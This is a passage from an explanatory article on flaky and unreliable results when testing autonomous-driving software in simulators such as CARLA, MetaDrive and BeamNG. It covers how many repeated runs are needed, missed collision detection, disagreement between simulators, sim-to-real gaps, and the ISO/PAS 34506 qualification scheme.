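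Flakiness also affects how many failures a search finds. When Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests on Pylot once each, the car came too close to another vehicle in 19 of them. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, the number rose to 66. The paper reports much larger increases for CARLA's rule-based driver, including one from 0 to 645, but these are hard to reconcile with the 66 tests that changed verdict on the same requirement.

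Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA to find out what varied. In one test, the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11, a vehicle lost control for no apparent reason, usually by spinning. The other 28 showed ordinary differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and narrowly missed it in others. Discarding runs that look broken would therefore leave most of the flakiness.

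### Where the variation comes from

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, ten times through each of 128 CARLA scenarios and found that 40 (31%) were flaky. In one, the TransFuser++ car met another car at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it got through safely, hit the other car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then hit both the other car and a motorcyclist.

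Their definition of flaky is broader than the usual one. A scenario is flaky if the number of violations differs between runs, so one that produces one collision in some runs and two in others counts even though the car fails every time.

In a follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the same team (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) used a newer version of CARLA. This time 96 of 220 scenarios (44%) were flaky, although each route was only about 150 metres long. They also compared the sensor readings and driving commands from repeated runs. In 217 scenarios, the runs had diverged by the third set of sensor readings, which suggests that CARLA doesn't set up the scene identically each time.

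Such differences often have no effect on the verdict. All 220 scenarios diverged at some point, but 124 still produced the same violations in every run. Small differences matter most when they change what another road user does. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes got ahead of the ego vehicle before cutting in, which led to a severe crash. In other runs it was still behind when it cut in, and the collision was milder.

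A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, was far more repeatable, with no flaky scenarios out of 200 in the first study and 3 out of 1,000 in the second. But its traffic includes no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver in those tests was also a small network that received distance measurements instead of camera images, so the results don't show that a camera-based test would be equally repeatable.

Cameras and neural networks also add variation between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a small mobile robot whose behaviour can vary because of how it acquires and processes images, how long its neural controller takes to run, and communication delays. If a network takes 50 milliseconds longer to respond in one run than in another, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 centimetres further before it reacts.

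Some of this variation comes from the driving software. Huai and colleagues reran 658 Apollo scenarios that had ended in a collision. Each round of reruns reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine rounds. Apollo's planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but because the modules run independently, the planner may receive a message slightly earlier or later and so plan from different information. In one scenario, Apollo cut in front of a waiting car and hit it in 4 of 20 runs.

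Message timing also varies in a real car, so a crash that happens in a fifth of the runs may well be a real danger. Birchler and colleagues discarded the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky when they built the data set for SDC-Scissor. That makes sense when training a program to predict verdicts, but a developer who did the same would discard the test in which Apollo collided with the waiting car.

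### How many repeats are enough

Suppose a car fails a test in 70% of runs, and each run is independent of the others. A tester who runs it once has a 30% chance of seeing a pass. With three runs, the chance that at least two fail is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

| Runs | Chance that most of them fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 15 | 95% |

The tester therefore needs 15 runs to be 95% sure that the majority verdict matches the scenario's more common outcome. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per scenario as a rule of thumb. With ten runs, the tester would see a majority of failures 85% of the time, a tie 10% of the time and a majority of passes 5% of the time.

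But a majority vote is a poor safety rule, because Apollo would pass the scenario where it hit the waiting car in 4 of 20 runs. The failure rate is more useful, but it takes many runs to measure. If 7 of 10 runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 35% to 93%. If 70 of 100 fail, it narrows to between 60% and 79%.

Repeats also matter after a repair. A single pass could easily be luck, because the old version passed 30% of the time. Three passes in a row would happen by luck less than 3% of the time.

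Running every test 15 times would cut the number of roads covered in a three-hour contest session from between 200 and 370 to between 13 and 25. Amini and colleagues instead trained classifiers to predict which tests were flaky, the first of which used only a single run of each test, and reran only the tests predicted to be flaky. With Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations instead of 10,000, although the worst runs it found were not quite as bad.

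### When the collision detector is wrong

Repeating a test doesn't help if the simulator makes the same mistake each time. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for collisions that CARLA's detector fails to register. In one example, the front corner of a car hits a bicycle's rear wheel and knocks the bicycle over, and the detector misses the collision even though it registers one in an almost identical run.

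An ordinary fuzzer seldom finds such cases, because it starts from safe scenarios and stops when the detector registers a collision. ICSFuzz starts from scenarios that are already collisions:

1. The researchers choose common types of crash, such as running into the car in front.
2. The program changes one setting at a time, such as a vehicle's speed, in small steps.
3. After each simulation, it calculates how much the three-dimensional boxes around the two road users overlapped.
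4. If the overlap reaches a threshold and CARLA's detector registered nothing, the program saves the run as a missed collision.
5. After a set number of runs without any collision, it moves on.

The researchers gave DriveFuzz the same check for missed collisions as ICSFuzz and compared the two. ICSFuzz found 10 to 20 times as many missed collisions and found them 20 to 70 times faster. CARLA's developers confirmed the missed collisions.

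Two bounding boxes can overlap slightly when the objects inside them haven't touched, because a box around a bicycle contains a lot of empty space and a box around a car extends past its rounded corners. A higher overlap threshold avoids these false alarms but misses light contact.

ICSFuzz searches only for collisions that the simulator's detector misses, and Fu and colleagues tested it only on CARLA. It doesn't check whether the detector also registers collisions when nothing touched. The known fault therefore makes a passed test less trustworthy, but not a failed one.

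CARLA can also count one collision several times. In the flakiest scenario that Osikowicz and colleagues found in their first study, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA counted between zero and five collisions. The researchers suspect a bug that lets the sensor register several collisions in a single frame. A verdict based on whether any collision occurred would be wrong only in the runs where CARLA counted zero, but a score that deducts points for each collision would vary between runs even though the car drove the same way.

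Testers can guard against both errors by using the vehicles' logged positions and shapes to calculate whether they touched, as ICSFuzz does, and then checking any run where the result differs from the collision detector's.

### When simulators disagree

A test can have the same result every time in one simulator and the opposite result in another. In their study of simulator ensembles, Sorokin and colleagues tested one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity's simulator but left it in BeamNG.tech and in Donkey, a simulator for small hobby cars.

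The road may have been part of the problem. Its sharpest bend has a curvature of 0.24. If the unit is per metre, as in the road generators described earlier, the bend has a radius of about 4 metres, which few full-size cars can manage.

Sorokin and colleagues developed MultiSim, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for roads and runs each candidate in two simulators. Each simulator gives the road a fitness value, and the search favours roads on which the car drives badly in both simulators and the two values are close. The team calls a failure valid, and treats it as evidence of a real defect, if it occurs in both simulators and in a third.

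On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method, *digital siblings*, reached 65%. It searches in each simulator separately and then combines the results, so each search can spend much of its time on failures that the other simulator would not reproduce.

Agreement between simulators is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that a failure or a pass would also occur on a real road. For example, they might all render road markings more cleanly than a real camera would see them, and so hide the same weakness in the driving system. A failure that occurs in only one simulator may be genuine if no other simulator models the relevant physics. If a car loses its grip in BeamNG.tech, which models how tyres deform, a pass in a simulator with a simpler tyre model is not a good reason to discard the failure.

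### Choosing between a cheap and a detailed simulator

SimFusion, a later tool by Sorokin and colleagues, saves time by using disagreement between a detailed simulator and a simpler one that runs 1.8 to 4 times as fast. The faster simulator gives the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and uses a simplified model of the car's motion.

The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two verdicts would match. During the search, SimFusion uses the simulator that takes less compute if the predicted chance of a match is above 80%, and the more detailed one otherwise.

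The two kinds of simulator produced the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Almost all of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of the scenarios failed in both simulators, so a scenario that failed in one usually passed in the other.

The developers prefer the detailed simulator when in doubt because the two possible errors have different consequences. Suppose 10 of 100 scenarios fail in the less detailed simulator, and each detailed simulation takes half a minute.

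- If some of the 10 failures are spurious, the tester can find out by rerunning all 10 in the detailed simulator, which takes 5 minutes.
- If some of the 90 passes conceal real failures, the tester would have to rerun all 90 to find them, which takes 45 minutes and removes most of the benefit of the cheap simulator.

In practice nobody reruns every scenario that passed, so the failures among them stay hidden. The search also treats those scenarios as safe and moves away from them, so it may miss similar failures nearby. A spurious failure can also misdirect the search, but rerunning the scenario in the detailed simulator will eventually reveal the error.

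SimFusion reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator, this time using the more detailed one, and 20% failed in the emergency-braking tests and 16% in the FrenetiX tests.

The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed. All methods had the same search time within each column.

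| Method | Emergency braking, Autoware Mini | Cut-in, Autoware Mini | Lane change, FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Surrogate model | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

The search time excludes the final confirmation runs and the initial training data, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware Mini.

Sorokin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the classifier, but their control experiment suggests that the classifier explains only part of it. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose between the two simulators at random was just 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. The random version would therefore still have found roughly twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone.

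These results provide little evidence about vision-based systems, because Autoware Mini detected obstacles with lidar and FrenetiX only plans motion. A simpler simulator that replaces camera images with exact positions can't expose a failure to recognise a pedestrian, so testing a camera-based system would probably require the detailed simulator much more often.

### When simulation differs from the road

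A simulator's results could differ from what happens in real driving even if it repeated every run exactly, detected every collision and produced the same results as every other simulator. Testers have to repeat some of the tests with a physical vehicle to check for this.

The Munich street test described earlier included a clear false failure: DAVE-2 failed with CARLA's own graphics on a street that it completed in the real car. The main cause was probably the graphics rather than the physics, because DAVE-2 succeeded with reconstructed images while CARLA still simulated the car's motion. A developer who had only the ordinary CARLA runs would have looked for a fault in the network.

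Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella's experiments with a small radio-controlled car provide less direct evidence. Their check on single images matched the drive's outcome less often on the physical car than in simulation, so a method that works well in simulation may be less reliable outside it. But the experiments didn't compare simulated and real verdicts on the same scenarios, so they don't show how many simulated failures would recur on the physical car.

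Small cars are a sensible compromise because they can leave the track without hurting anyone. Tests with them show how a network performs with real light, a real lens and real delays, but little about how a full-size car brakes or grips the road. Birchler and colleagues mention in their SensoDat paper that drones also behave differently in simulated tests than in the real world.

Repeating a sample of simulated failures on a test track gives only a rough estimate of how many would recur. If a team repeats 20 and 14 recur, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The team would also have to repeat some of the simulated passes to find failures that the simulator missed. Each test would need several repeats, because physical runs also vary, for instance with the light and the temperature of the tyres.

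### Qualifying a simulator under ISO/PAS 34506

In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the first international scheme for judging whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy enough to test automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme qualifies environments at three levels: how well the environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the result to support an application for approval under UN Regulation 185, but they must still meet the regulation's requirements.

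The announcement contains no pass marks, such as a maximum share of flaky tests. But the three levels suggest how an assessor could deal with each of the problems above:

| Problem | What an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|
| Verdicts change between runs | Performance: the share of tests that change verdict when repeated. Usage: a minimum number of repeats |
| The collision detector is wrong | Performance: a comparison with contact calculated from positions. Development: a list of known bugs and new checks after each update |
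| Simulators disagree | Usage: confirmation of important results in a second simulator |
| Simulation differs from the road | Performance: a comparison with track tests. Usage: a rule against testing outside the conditions compared |

This scheme handles disagreement between simulators least well, because each simulator is qualified separately. Two simulators could each match track tests closely enough to qualify, and a driving system could still pass in one and fail in the other on a scenario that neither team had tried on a track.

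Newer simulators may need further rules. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British self-driving company that contributed to the standard, welcomed it but hoped it would "develop further to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". If a neural network generates the simulator's images, an assessor would have to check whether they look realistic and how long a run can last before they drift.

Even an accurate simulator can report many false failures when real ones are rare. Suppose a simulator gives the correct result 99% of the time, and the driving software would really fail in 10 of 1,000 scenarios. The simulator should detect nearly all 10, but it will also wrongly report a failure in about 1% of the other 990, or about 10 scenarios. About half of the reported failures would then be false.

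Using a search to generate scenarios can make simulator-caused failures a bigger problem, because the search homes in on errors in the simulator as readily as on faults in the driving software. For example, if CARLA's physics goes wrong when a car clips a kerb at a certain angle, a search may produce hundreds of crashes at that kerb. An assessment of the simulator based on ordinary driving could easily miss such an error, so testers who use a search should also check a sample of the failures it finds, preferably with a physical vehicle.
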